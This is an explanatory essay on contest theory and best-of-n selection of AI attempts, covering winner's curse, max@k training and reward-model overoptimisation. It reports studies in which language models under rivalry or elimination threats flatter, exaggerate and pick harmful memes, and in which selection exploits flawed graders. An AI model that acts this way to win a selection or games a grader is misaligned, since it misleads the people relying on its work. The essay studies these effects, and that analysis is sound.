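The share of entrants who win a prize strongly influences risk-taking. Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, studied contests in which a fixed proportion of entrants win. If fewer than half win, an entrant should make their own result more variable and less like everyone else's. If more than half win, the entrant should do the opposite, because an average result is good enough and a gamble mainly adds a chance of falling below the cutoff. In their model, this holds whatever the other entrants do.

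Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, found that an entrant should take as much risk as possible from a weak position and as little as possible from a strong one. A team far behind on a leaderboard will probably lose with a safe entry, while the leader could lose an almost certain win by taking a risk. But in the model in *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), both entrants take a risk when its average return is high, and only the one who is behind takes it when the average return is low.

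Risk also affects effort. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, added a choice of risk to Lazear and Rosen's model and found that contestants take too much risk and work too little. Riskier methods make near ties less common, so extra effort is less likely to decide the winner. (Overconfidence can weaken this effect. In *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025), contestants who overestimate what their ability adds to their output may take less risk than rational ones.)

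In the earlier example with two entrants and a prize of 100, doubling the standard deviation of luck from 10 to 20 would cut each entrant's effort from 2.8 to 1.4. That would hurt an employer who needs good work from everyone, and Hvide shows that giving the top prize to the most moderate output can restore effort and limit risk. But a buyer who uses only the better entry would gain, because the expected quality of that entry would rise from 8.5 to 12.7 if the luck is real quality and not grading error.

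Even when contestants choose their own risks, a single prize may be the best way to award the prize money. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) models contestants who choose their effort and can add any risk that leaves their average output unchanged. Winner-take-all produces the most effort for a wide variety of cost functions, and in many cases the highest expected best output too. A buyer who dislikes variation may prefer to split the prize among more contestants. The paper's example of contestants choosing different risks is the Rainhill Trials of 1829, a contest for the best locomotive. One entrant relied on a horse for power, and another brought an innovative engine that could have been extremely powerful or failed completely. *Rocket*, a steam locomotive that combined several recent innovations, won.

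The assumption that risk leaves average performance unchanged matters. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021) shows that winner-take-all gives the best average performance if gambling raises the average, while equal rewards do if gambling lowers it. The risky engine lowers the average from 70 to 58, so a buyer who had to use all eight engines would not want a single prize.

Some buyers also want to hire the winner, and risk-taking can make a contest worse at identifying the most able entrant. According to *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020), the large prizes and long odds of a very competitive contest encourage weaker entrants in particular to take risks. *Risk Taking in Selection Contests* (Hvide and Kristiansen, 2000) gives an example in which half of potential contestants are highly able. If both play safe, an able contestant always beats a less able one. If they gamble,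 an able contestant has a 25% chance of the best possible result and a less able one has a 20% chance, and both otherwise get the worst possible result.

With two contestants, everyone plays safe, and an able person wins 75% of the time. With three, a less able contestant who plays safe has a one-in-twelve chance, because both rivals must also be less able and the contestant must then win a three-way tie. Gambling raises that chance to 20%, so less able contestants gamble, and the chance that an able person wins falls to 66.5%. (The proof gives 48.5%, but the winning chances it lists for each type imply 66.5%.) With a very large number of contestants, everyone gambles, and an able person wins about 56% of the time.

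## When being selected is an incentive for an AI agent

The findings on effort and risk concern people who gain something by winning and change their work in order to win. One could extend them to AI agents with this argument:

1. Several entrants attempt the same task, a grader ranks their work, and the buyer uses only the top entry.
2. Each entrant gains if the buyer picks its entry and loses out if the buyer picks another.
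3. Each entrant knows this while working, or has already adapted to it.
4. Each entrant can respond by changing its effort, its method or the risks it takes.
5. Best-of-n selection is therefore just a contest, and contest theory predicts how the entrants will behave.

The first premise is true of all best-of-n selection. The others depend on where the attempts come from.

| Source of the attempts | Does each entrant gain by beating the others? | Does it know this, or has it adapted to it? | Can it respond? | Does contest theory apply? |
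|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed model with no information about the selection | No | No | No, there is nothing to respond to | No |
| A fixed model whose prompt mentions rivals or a prize | Only according to the prompt | Yes, from the prompt | Yes | It suggests what to test, but its predictions may fail |
| A model in training, with rewards for being best | No, all the attempts help to train one model | Yes, through training | Yes, as training changes the model | Partly, mainly on risk |
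| Firms that supply agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Sampling a fixed model

Neither running a fixed model more times nor keeping only the best result changes how any one run performs. The database firm ranks its eight engines only after the agents have finished, so no run gains or loses anything from its engine's rank.

The model may still work hard on the task because its developer trained it to, but if it doesn't know about the other runs, the firm's decision to keep only one engine gives it no extra reason to. That can change if the model learns about the other runs, for example by finding a table of earlier scores in its working folder.

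### Telling a model about its rivals

A buyer can also mention rivals or a prize in the prompt. This may change the model's behaviour, even if the prize is fictitious and the model's weights stay the same, because a language model's output depends on its prompt.

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) put four leading models into group debates. In each round, every model saw all the earlier proposals and wrote a new one. In the competitive version, the researchers told each model that its first priority was to complete the task. They also told it that the debate was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would disappear from the platform. An AI judge then scored the proposals for competitive behaviour: flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated claims and personal attacks.

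| Task | Correctness, ordinary debate | Correctness, competitive debate | Competitive behaviour, ordinary debate | Competitive behaviour, competitive debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard search questions | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Open research questions | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 1.18 |

Correctness is the share of right answers for the search questions, and how true the factual claims are on average for the other two tasks. Competition did the most damage on tasks with no single right answer.

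Competition did not worsen every result. On the research questions, the share of debates that drifted from the topic fell from 25.4% to 17.5% under competition. A larger field didn't worsen accuracy or behaviour on the search questions. With ten models, accuracy in the competitive debate was 0.23 and the score for competitive behaviour was 0.11, though the group included six additional models, so size was not the only difference. Ma and colleagues also added a fair judge, which commented on the quality of the proposals after each round. This reduced competitive behaviour on all three tasks, but it cut accuracy on the search questions from 0.20 to 0.10, perhaps because it discouraged the speculative guesses that such questions require.

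Much of the change was in how the models presented their work. Boasting might sway a human or AI grader, but it would not make a database engine faster. The study also can't separate the effects of rivalry and the threat, because the same prompt introduced both.

In an experiment in *MemeEconomy*, by Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), language models played investors who earned points, called karma, by posting memes about news events. In each round, a model chose a meme and an online community for it. Some memes were harmful, for instance because they contained slurs or false claims about real people. The prompt included a threat that offensive memes had a 30% chance of being removed, which would reduce the model's karma.

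When the researchers doubled the karma target and told models that they were losing and close to elimination, all ten models picked harmful memes more often, by 14.8 percentage points on average. Sakib and colleagues then varied parts of this prompt separately, using three of the models and the same 33 events each time:

| Change to the prompt | Change in harmful picks (percentage points) | 95% interval |
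|---|---|---|
| Ask for as much karma as possible | −2.0 | −12.2 to 8.2 |
| Add threatening language only | −3.0 | −10.1 to 3.0 |
| Double the target, with no elimination | −1.0 | −10.2 to 8.2 |
| Add an elimination rule in calm language | +9.2 | 1.0 to 17.3 |

Asking for a high score, the change most like offering a prize, had no clear effect, although the interval is too wide to rule out a moderate one. Only the elimination rule clearly increased harmful picks.

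Even then, the models did not respond like the entrants in contest theory, who weigh what they might win against what they must give up to compete. After allowing for removals, the best harmful meme earned about half as much on average as the best funny one. Harmful memes that escaped removal had only a slightly higher payoff, so they offered little even to an entrant who was behind, for whom a gamble with a low average can make sense. Raising the stated chance of removal to 50% did not reduce harmful picks. When the models advised a client instead of investing for themselves, harmful picks rose by 9.1 points, although the models no longer had anything at stake, even in the story. The elimination rule may have affected the models mainly by suggesting that ordinary choices would not be enough.

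Sakib and colleagues also ran a tournament in which all ten models played at once and saw a live leaderboard. Models that posted to the same community in the same round each earned 30% less. The three models with the lowest share of harmful picks, between 21% and 24%, took the top three places, and the two with the highest, 87.5% and 91.7%, took the bottom two. Mistral Large came fourth even though half its picks were harmful.

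The tournament had no matched control without competition, but the ten models had also played alone under the milder prompt. Compared with those runs, four models picked fewer harmful memes in the tournament and six picked more. The average rate rose only from 43% to 46%. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 39% to 22%, while Gemma 3 27B's rose from 72% to 92%. This is weak evidence that competition alone makes models behave worse.

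Sakib and colleagues conclude that penalties did not deter the models in the tournament, because the models picked harmful memes 63.3% of the time after a removal and 34.5% of the time otherwise. But harmful posts were more likely to lead to removals, so the rounds after a removal probably came disproportionately from models that consistently picked harmful memes. The test with a 50% chance of removal is better evidence of whether penalties deter models.

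Competition can also affect which answer an agent submits without changing how it produces answers. *ALIGN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which several agents each generate a set of candidate answers but submit only one. Another model ranks the submissions, and over several rounds each agent learns to favour candidates that rank well and that it generated often. The weights of the underlying models don't change. Zhu and colleagues report that this method beat single agents and other ways of combining answers on a range of reasoning benchmarks. They also prove that, with the same total number of candidates, several agents can serve the buyer at least as well as one if the agents are alike and their preferences don't conflict with the buyer's. The candidates exist before the competition starts, so it can't make the agents work harder on them. A buyer who can grade every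 candidate has less need for this method.

### Training a model on its best attempts

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt a task many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Selection can then influence the model's behaviour even if no prompt mentions it.

Ordinary training maximises the average reward of a single attempt. A buyer who plans to keep the best of *k* attempts cares about max@k instead. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, show how to estimate it from *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*. The method is to take every possible group of *k* attempts, note the highest reward in each, and average the results. If the rewards in ascending order are *g₁* to *gₙ*, this gives

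estimated max@k = Σ C(*i* − 1, *k* − 1) × *gᵢ* / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and the sum runs from *i* = *k* to *n*. Suppose four attempts earn 0, 2, 4 and 10, and *k* is 2. There are six pairs. The reward of 2 is the highest in one of them, 4 in two and 10 in three, so the estimate is

(1 × 2 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 10)/6 = 6.67

The average reward is only 4. A model that always earns 5 has a better average, but its max@2 is also 5. Ordinary training would therefore favour the steady model, and max@2 training would favour the erratic one. (The estimator is correct on average over many sets of four attempts. If the erratic model really produced these four rewards equally often, its true max@2 would be 6, because two attempts can earn the same reward.)

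Many training methods compare attempts with one another. One widely used method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), scores each of several attempts at the same problem by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, use a comparison designed for max@k. They credit each attempt with the amount by which it beats the best of *k* − 1 others, averaged over all the possible sets of others. An attempt that doesn't beat them gets zero for that comparison. They then subtract a baseline, calculated without the attempt in question, which makes the credits add up to zero. The table applies both methods to the example and compares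 them with a prize of 10 for first place, from which the average payment of 2.5 has been subtracted:

| Reward | GRPO, before dividing by the standard deviation | max@2 training | Prize for first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −2.67 | −2.5 |
| 2 | −2 | −2.67 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.33 | −2.5 |
| 10 | +6 | +6.67 | +7.5 |

GRPO neither encourages nor discourages the attempt that earned 4, because its reward is exactly average. Training on max@2 makes that attempt less likely, because it adds less to the best score in a pair than the other attempts do on average.

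An entrant who narrowly beats a rival wins the whole prize, whereas max@k training gives almost no extra credit to an attempt that narrowly beats the next best one, because the credit depends on the margin between them. That margin is also what the attempt adds for a buyer who would otherwise use the next best one.

The attempts also aren't rivals with separate interests, so the second premise of the argument fails. They all come from one model, and training adjusts that model to improve the best result in the group, so they are more like a team that succeeds if one member does well. The equation that balances the chance of a prize against the effort required has no direct counterpart here unless the developer reduces the reward for long or expensive attempts.

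The findings on risk do carry over. Walder and Karkhanis illustrate this with a toy model whose output is a number drawn from a normal distribution. The reward rises as the number approaches 1 but drops to zero above 1. If only one attempt counts, the best policy aims well below 1. With a larger *k*, it aims closer to 1, so more attempts overshoot and earn nothing, but at least one is more likely to land just below the limit. A single prize favours the risky database engine for the same reason.

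### Results of training for several attempts

Ordinary training can make a model worse for a buyer who wants many attempts. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a coding model with GRPO, using the fraction of tests passed as the reward. The model's chance of solving a CodeContests problem in one attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeded (pass@128) fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. Pass@k is max@k with a reward of 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for an incorrect one. Training had made the model more confident and its attempts more alike. Bagirov and colleagues adapted max@k training to reuse attempts from slightly older versions of the model, and reported gains of up to 3.7 percentage points in max@k over other methods.

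Walder and Karkhanis found a similar tradeoff on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Gemma 2 9B solved 22.2% of the problems in one attempt and 42.6% within 16 attempts when they trained it for single attempts, compared with 20.7% and 48.4% when they trained it for the best of eight. Training Llama 3.1 8B for the best of eight instead of single attempts lowered its one-attempt rate from 51.2% to 48.6% and raised its 16-attempt rate from 56.8% to 61.9%. They report that a developer can often improve both rates by changing *k*, the number of attempts the model is trained for, during training.

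Takashiro and colleagues later introduced a baseline that makes this kind of training less noisy. Compared with Walder and Karkhanis's method, it reduced the variance of the training signal by an average of 77.4% on a small Llama model. It also raised pass@256, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, by 2.4% on that model and 5.2% on a Qwen model.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an ideal objective that combines pass@*k* for every value of *k*, with weight 1/*k*, instead of choosing one value. The method approximates this objective by averaging the training signal over the successful attempts instead of over all attempts. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, that success counts eight times as much as in the simplest form of ordinary training, while a problem it solves every time counts the same in both. Difficult problems therefore have more influence.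 On mathematical reasoning, when a perfect grader checked the answers, the method used repeated attempts up to 20 times as efficiently as GRPO.

A buyer who runs the finished model eight times is again sampling a fixed model, but training may have made it tend to take risks that help only if someone keeps the best of several attempts. A buyer who wants just one attempt might do better with a model from ordinary training.

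### Tournaments during training

Some tasks have no objective score, so developers rank attempts instead. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write long research reports. It wrote eight reports on each question, and a larger model compared them in random pairs using a list of criteria. The winners advanced until one report remained. Each win earned one point, so the champion received three points and the four reports that lost in the first round received none. The researchers ran up to eight tournaments on each question, added up the points, and rescaled them so that the best report received about 1 and the worst 0. In another version, reports competed in groups of four, and two from each group advanced.

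Comparing two reports is often easier than scoring each one, as Lazear and Rosen argued about executives. But if all the reports improve together, their chances of beating one another don't change. Yang and colleagues point out that you can't tell from the tournament reward whether the model is improving, so they measured its progress on a separate benchmark.

This method awards points for every win, so despite its name, it works like a series of smaller prizes rather than a winner-take-all contest. It rewards reports that usually beat the others. Unlike max@k training, which aims to improve the best report, it aims to improve each one.

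After two passes through the training data, the best tournament setting scored 55.1 on the benchmark, and the best of six other training methods scored 50.7. But Yang and colleagues tried ten tournament settings, with a single training run for each, and picking the best of ten favours a lucky run. The ten settings averaged 51.8, and four scored below the best alternative. The method may well be an improvement, but probably a smaller one than the top result suggests.

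These scores came from the same model that had judged the tournaments, so the trained model might only have learned to write reports that this judge scores highly. Yang and colleagues therefore had a different model rescore reports from an earlier stage of training. The four tournament settings in this test scored between 38.6 and 43.1, and the best alternative scored 35.5. The check was useful because one alternative ranked second among the alternatives under the original judge and last under the new one. However, both judges belong to the Qwen family, so they may share some biases.

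The advantage was smaller on a benchmark of professional health questions. All four tournament settings beat the methods that scored each answer separately, but comparing every pair of answers beat three of the four. Comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons for eight answers, while one tournament takes seven.

### Contests between firms that supply agents

A firm that sells an agent's work gains when a buyer chooses that work. The firm knows this and can respond, because it decides which model to run and how many tokens to use (the small units of text that determine the cost of running a model). If several firms compete for one payment, all the premises of the argument are true, so contest theory applies to them.

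Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a simpler arrangement with one supplier and no rivals. The buyer sees the quality of the work but not which model the supplier used or how many tokens it spent. Paying by the token would reward long-windedness, so the buyer pays a share *α* of the work's value. With *x* tokens, a model reaches

quality = *M* × (1 − e^(−*kx*))

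where *M* is the best quality the model can achieve and *k* (here unrelated to the number of attempts) determines how quickly it gets there. If a token costs *c*, on the same scale as quality, the supplier's profit is *α* × quality − *cx*. The supplier adds tokens until the extra payment for one more equals its cost, which gives

quality = *M* × (1 − *τ*/*α*), with *τ* = *c*/(*Mk*)

Below the share *τ*, the supplier has no reason to spend tokens on that model. This is like the balance between reward and effort in a contest, except that pay here depends on quality, not rank.

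The supplier also chooses between models. Suppose a cheap model can reach at most 60% accuracy and a strong one 90%, with values of *τ* of 4% and 9%. The supplier uses whichever model earns it more:

| Share paid to the supplier | Model it chooses | Accuracy | Value the buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Cheap | 48% | 38.4 |
| 30% | Cheap | 52% | 36.4 |
| 41% | Cheap | 54% | 31.9 |
| 42% | Strong | 71% | 41.0 |
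| 60% | Strong | 77% | 30.6 |

Accuracy rises slowly until the share reaches about 42%, when the supplier switches to the strong model and accuracy jumps by 17 points. If the buyer could insist on the strong model, a 30% share would be best and would leave the buyer with 44.1. But the buyer can't see which model the supplier is using, and at 30% the supplier would use the cheap one.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted their model to pairs of open-weight language models on mathematics and general knowledge questions. Simple learning algorithms playing the buyer and the supplier settled close to the contract and choices the theory predicted.

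The same reasoning suggests that when only the winner of a contest earns anything, each supplier has less reason to pay for extra quality as more suppliers enter. A supplier might cut its token budget slightly at first and then switch to a cheap model, so quality could fall suddenly.

Suppliers on a public leaderboard can also choose how many versions of an agent to test before they publish one. Suppose two suppliers have equally good agents and their scores differ only by chance. One tests a single version, while the other privately tests eight and publishes only the highest score. The second supplier will score higher eight times in nine, because each of the nine scores is equally likely to be the highest. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the second supplier's published score will be about 14 points too high on average. Retesting the chosen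 version on fresh cases would remove this advantage. If the versions differ in quality, however, private testing also helps the supplier find a better one.

A buyer could hold a contest between three firms that each run an AI agent eight times and enter the best result. Contest theory would help explain how the firms choose their models, budgets and number of runs, but it would not apply to the 24 runs themselves.

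## What picking the top scorer gains, and why its score is too high

Keeping the top-scoring attempt raises the expected score and usually raises the expected true value too, but by less. In the simplest case, the attempts are independent, and the grader scores each one once and gives no feedback between them.

### Eight attempts and a noisy grader

Suppose that true values follow a normal distribution, and that the grader's errors are also normal, average zero and have nothing to do with true value. The variances then add up:

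var(score) = var(value) + var(error)

As before, *m*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, so the winner's score exceeds the mean score by *m*(*n*) × sd(score) on average, where sd is the standard deviation.

Only part of this advantage is real. Among attempts with the same score, the expected true value is

average + (score − average) × var(value)/var(score)

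This holds for every score, including the winner's, so the winner's expected true advantage is

*m*(*n*) × sd(score) × var(value)/var(score)

For eight database engines, *m*(8) is 1.42. If true value and error each have a standard deviation of 10, the standard deviation of the score is 14.1. The winner's score is then about 1.42 × 14.1 = 20 points above average, and its true value is about 10 points above average. The other 10 points are the winner's curse. If the average score is 70 and the winner scores 90, the firm should expect an engine worth about 80.

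The result depends heavily on the size of the errors:

| Standard deviation of error | Winner's score above average | Winner's true value above average | Winner's curse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 15.9 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 20.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 20 | 31.8 | 6.4 | 25.5 |

A noisier grader produces a higher top score but picks a worse winner, so a high top score is not evidence that the grader is good.

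Despite the winner's curse, the top scorer is still the best choice, because in this model the expected true value rises with the score. But it may not be the best engine. With two engines and both standard deviations at 10, the higher scorer is truly better 75% of the time. The same uncertainty affects rankings of AI models. On data calibrated to a public leaderboard of language models, *The Leaderboard Lottery* found that the reported winner was the best only 0 to 58% of the time.

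A perfect grader would gain 14.2 points from eight engines, and the noisy grader gains 10.1, or 71% as much. In the normal model, this share equals the correlation between score and true value among attempts at the same task. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested an AI judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. Picking the response the judge scored highest captured 21% of the gain from perfect selection, fairly close to the 27% the normal model predicts.

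More attempts bring diminishing returns. With both standard deviations at 10, going from one engine to eight adds 10.1 points of true value. Going from eight to 16 costs as much as the first eight but adds only 2.4 points. A total gain of 23 points would take about 1,000 engines.

Better grading can get the same improvement more cheaply. If all the error came from independent fluctuations in timing, timing each of the eight engines four times as often would halve the error's standard deviation and raise the true gain from 10.1 to 12.7. That is slightly more than the firm would get by running the agent eight more times. Repeated timing would not help if the error came from unrepresentative test queries.

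### The winner's curse in choosing prompts

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measured the effect in the common job of choosing the best prompt, or instructions, for a language model. It tested candidate prompts on two small models and three text classification tasks, recording which test items each model got right with each prompt. It then repeatedly drew 1 to 100 prompts and 20 to 200 items from these records, each time comparing the winning prompt's score on the drawn items with its accuracy on fresh data.

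The winner's score was more inflated when there were more prompts to choose from. The bias was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so four times as many items would roughly halve it. With 100 prompts and 100 items, the bias reached 8.8 percentage points on one task. The normal model would predict about 11.5 points if all 100 prompts had a true accuracy of 70% and independent errors.

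Real prompts have correlated errors because they are tested on the same items and tend to get the same ones right. In this study, pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. A correction that treated all the prompts as independent overshot badly, while one based on the smaller effective number worked much better. This suggests that the correlation reduces the bias, although the abstract says it adds to it.

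Correlation between grading errors can reduce the winner's curse. In the database example, suppose half the variance of the grading error is common to all eight engines, perhaps because the test queries suit a design they all use. The common part raises or lowers every score equally, so it can't affect which engine wins. The winner's curse falls from 10.1 points to 5.8, and the true gain rises from 10.1 to 11.6. But engines that share a design probably also have similar true values. If half the variance of true value is common to them as well, the true gain falls to 7.1, because the engines differ less in true value.

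Prompts written by a language model were the least diverse for their number. Each counted as 0.02 to 0.04 independent prompts, compared with 0.14 to 0.24 for prompts written by hand and for paraphrases or mutations of existing prompts. This comparison could be misleading if the groups differed in size, because adding similar prompts makes a group larger without making it much more diverse.

The study also examined how to divide a fixed budget between trying more prompts and testing each on more items. On tasks where accuracy was already close to its ceiling, using almost the whole budget to test on more items worked best. On a task with more room for improvement, trying more prompts kept helping even though the prompts were so alike.

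All these figures come from selection alone. If a search uses earlier scores to write new prompts, reusing the same items can add another bias, which *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also addresses. But in one real search of this kind, resampling the stored records reproduced the measured bias on all three tasks.

### When more attempts make the winner worse

In the normal model, the winner's curse and the winner's true value both grow with *n*. A larger *n* may waste money, but it never leads the buyer to a worse engine on average. This no longer holds if the errors have heavier tails than true quality, because the highest scores then come mostly from very large errors. It also fails if the errors grow among high scorers, so that a higher score stops indicating a better engine.

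When grading errors have a heavy tail, so that a few are very large, picking the top scorer from more attempts can produce a worse winner. Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the grader measures them exactly except that a timing fault adds 1,000 points to 1% of engines at random. Any engine with the fault beats every engine without it. A single engine picked at random is worth 50 on average. With 15 attempts, there is a 14% chance that at least one has the fault, and the winner is worth about 88 on average. With 175 attempts, that chance rises to 83%, and the winner's average value falls to 70.

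Errors that grow among high scorers can do more damage. Suppose an engine's true value equals its percentile in the distribution of scores, so an engine at the 60th percentile is worth 60. The exception is the top 5%, which get their speed by using so much memory that they are worth only 20 to the firm. The expected value of the winner is then:

| Attempts | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|
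| 1 | 46 |
| 5 | 66 |
| 8 | 63 |
| 16 | 51 |
| 50 | 26 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found this kind of rise and fall in language models. Their graders were reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Human judges would have been expensive, so they used a larger reward model instead. They treated its scores as the true reward and used its judgements to train the graders, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then used each grader to select the highest-scoring of *n* answers and checked that answer's true reward.

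They found that the gain in true reward followed the formula

gain = *d* × (*α* − *βd*), with *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Here *d* measures how far selection shifts the distribution of answers from the model's normal output. The gain rises at a rate *α* at first, and *β* determines how quickly it turns into a loss. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and falls to zero when *d* is twice as large. Because *d* grows slowly with *n*, the decline can take many more answers than the rise. If the gain peaked at eight answers, it would not reach zero until about 335.

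Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also worked for up to 60,000. Larger graders had smaller values of *β*, and more training data also improved the results. Graders trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

They derived the same relation between score and true value as in the normal model and concluded that it could not explain the fall. They attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike those the graders were trained on. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a grader may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

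Later work found that the decline depends on the quality of the grader. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, compared a strong and a weak reward model as graders of harmlessness, selecting from up to 256 responses. With the weak grader, picking the top scorer from many responses gave worse results. A softer rule, which picks at random but favours higher-scoring responses to an adjustable degree, reduced the damage.

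In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how the best achievable gain depends on the grader's training data. They repeated Gao and colleagues' design with larger models. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied the true reward, and they trained graders with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each grader, they tried values of *n* up to 8,192 and recorded the highest true gain.

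This peak rose roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, a quantity that grows by only 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000. When the comparisons contained no wrong labels, this formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in the peak among graders trained on different numbers of comparisons. But the plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than for the exact formula.

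Aouad and colleagues also proved that when true values are normally distributed, the gain has an upper limit set by the amount of selection or the amount of information in the comparisons, whichever is smaller. A buyer who draws more attempts without improving the grader will eventually gain nothing more from them.

### Finding the best number of attempts

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use the term *hacking threshold* for the point where more selection starts to reduce true value. They developed a method, HedgeTune, to find it. To calibrate the method, the buyer needs a sample of attempts with both scores and true values. The true values might come from a more expensive grader. After calibration, the method needs only the ordinary scores.

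It first converts each score to a percentile *u* between 0 and 1. The best of *n* attempts is below percentile *u* only if all *n* are, which has probability *uⁿ*, so the winner's percentile has density *n* × *uⁿ*⁻¹. If *r*(*u*) is the average true value at percentile *u*, the winner's expected true value is

∫ *r*(*u*) × *n* × *uⁿ*⁻¹ d*u*

Increasing *n* slightly moves weight from percentiles below e^(−1/*n*) to percentiles above it. At *n* = 5 the dividing line is the 82nd percentile. More attempts help as long as the extra weight above the line is worth more than the lost weight below it. At the hacking threshold the two are equal:

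∫ *r*(*u*) × (1 + *n* ln *u*) × *uⁿ*⁻¹ d*u* = 0

For the engines whose top 5% use too much memory, the solution is about 4.6 attempts, which rounds to the five that gave the best result in the table.

The expected true value has at most one turning point if *r*(*u*) itself changes direction no more than once. Khalaf and colleagues state this conclusion as a theorem for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. The random timing fault is a counterexample, because the winner's expected value rises to 88, falls to 70, and then rises again to 90 at 1,000 attempts. By then about ten engines have the fault, and the grader picks the best of those ten. When *r*(*u*) changes direction more than once, the equation can have several solutions, so a buyer should look at the whole curve.

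In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made a grader that was accurate except among the top-scoring responses, where higher scores meant lower true reward. Even when this affected only the top 5% of 60,000 responses, from about 50 attempts onward a well-tuned version of the softer rule produced about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n selection.

They also trained small reward models on up to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with 25% of the labels wrong, and tested them on 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In the runs where true reward rose and then fell, stopping at the threshold avoided the decline. When a grader's scores consistently conflicted with the true reward, it was best not to select at all.

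### Average value or win rate

Even with the best choice of *n*, another selection rule might do better. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reached a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n than Huang and colleagues had in 2025. The two analyses differ in what the buyer wants and in what it means for a grader to be accurate:

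| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's aim | High average true value | A high chance of beating a randomly chosen attempt (the win rate) |
| Measure of grading error | Average squared difference between score and true value | How often the grader ranks a random pair wrongly |
| Best-of-n with the right *n* | Can be worse than a more complicated rule | As good as any rule, up to a logarithmic factor |
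| Best-of-n with too large an *n* | Can select bad attempts | Can select bad attempts |

Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is often the more natural aim, because developers usually train and evaluate reward models on pairwise comparisons. Multiplying every score by ten would greatly change the squared error without changing the winner.

In their analysis, the shortfall from an ideal rule has two parts. One comes from the risk that no attempt is good enough, which falls as *n* grows. The other comes from the grader's mistakes, which matter more as *n* grows because selection can make any type of attempt up to *n* times as common among winners as among single attempts. If the grader badly overrates 1% of engines, those engines could be almost 8% of the winners when the firm picks from eight. The best *n* balances these two risks.

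The choice between the two aims matters most when a bad result can be disastrous. An engine that is slightly slower than average and one that destroys the firm's data both lose to an average engine, but the second lowers average value far more. Sriraman and Block show that a grader can rank almost every pair correctly and still lead to a large loss in average value. The database firm should therefore not rely on their result unless it has ruled out disasters another way. If the only possible values are success and failure, average value and win rate are equivalent, and both analyses support best-of-n with the right *n*.

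Sriraman and Block also propose choosing at random from the top-scoring fraction of attempts. If the fraction is fixed, adding attempts no longer makes the selection more extreme. For the engines with an overrated top 5%, a random choice from the top quarter of a very large number would be worth 72 on average, compared with 66 for the best of five. But the buyer has to choose a suitable fraction, because a random choice from the top 5% would always give an engine worth 20.

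### Pass/fail graders

Many graders only pass or fail an attempt. Suppose 20% of an agent's attempts are correct, and the grader passes all of these and 10% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 attempts, it passes 20 correct ones and 8 wrong ones, so a passing attempt is correct 20/28, or 71%, of the time. Drawing more attempts doesn't change this percentage, because the grader gives every passing attempt the same result.

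More attempts only raise the chance that at least one passes. The chance of a correct result is 66% with eight attempts and 71.1% with 16, and it never exceeds 71.4%. With a perfect grader, it would be 83% with eight attempts and 97% with 16.

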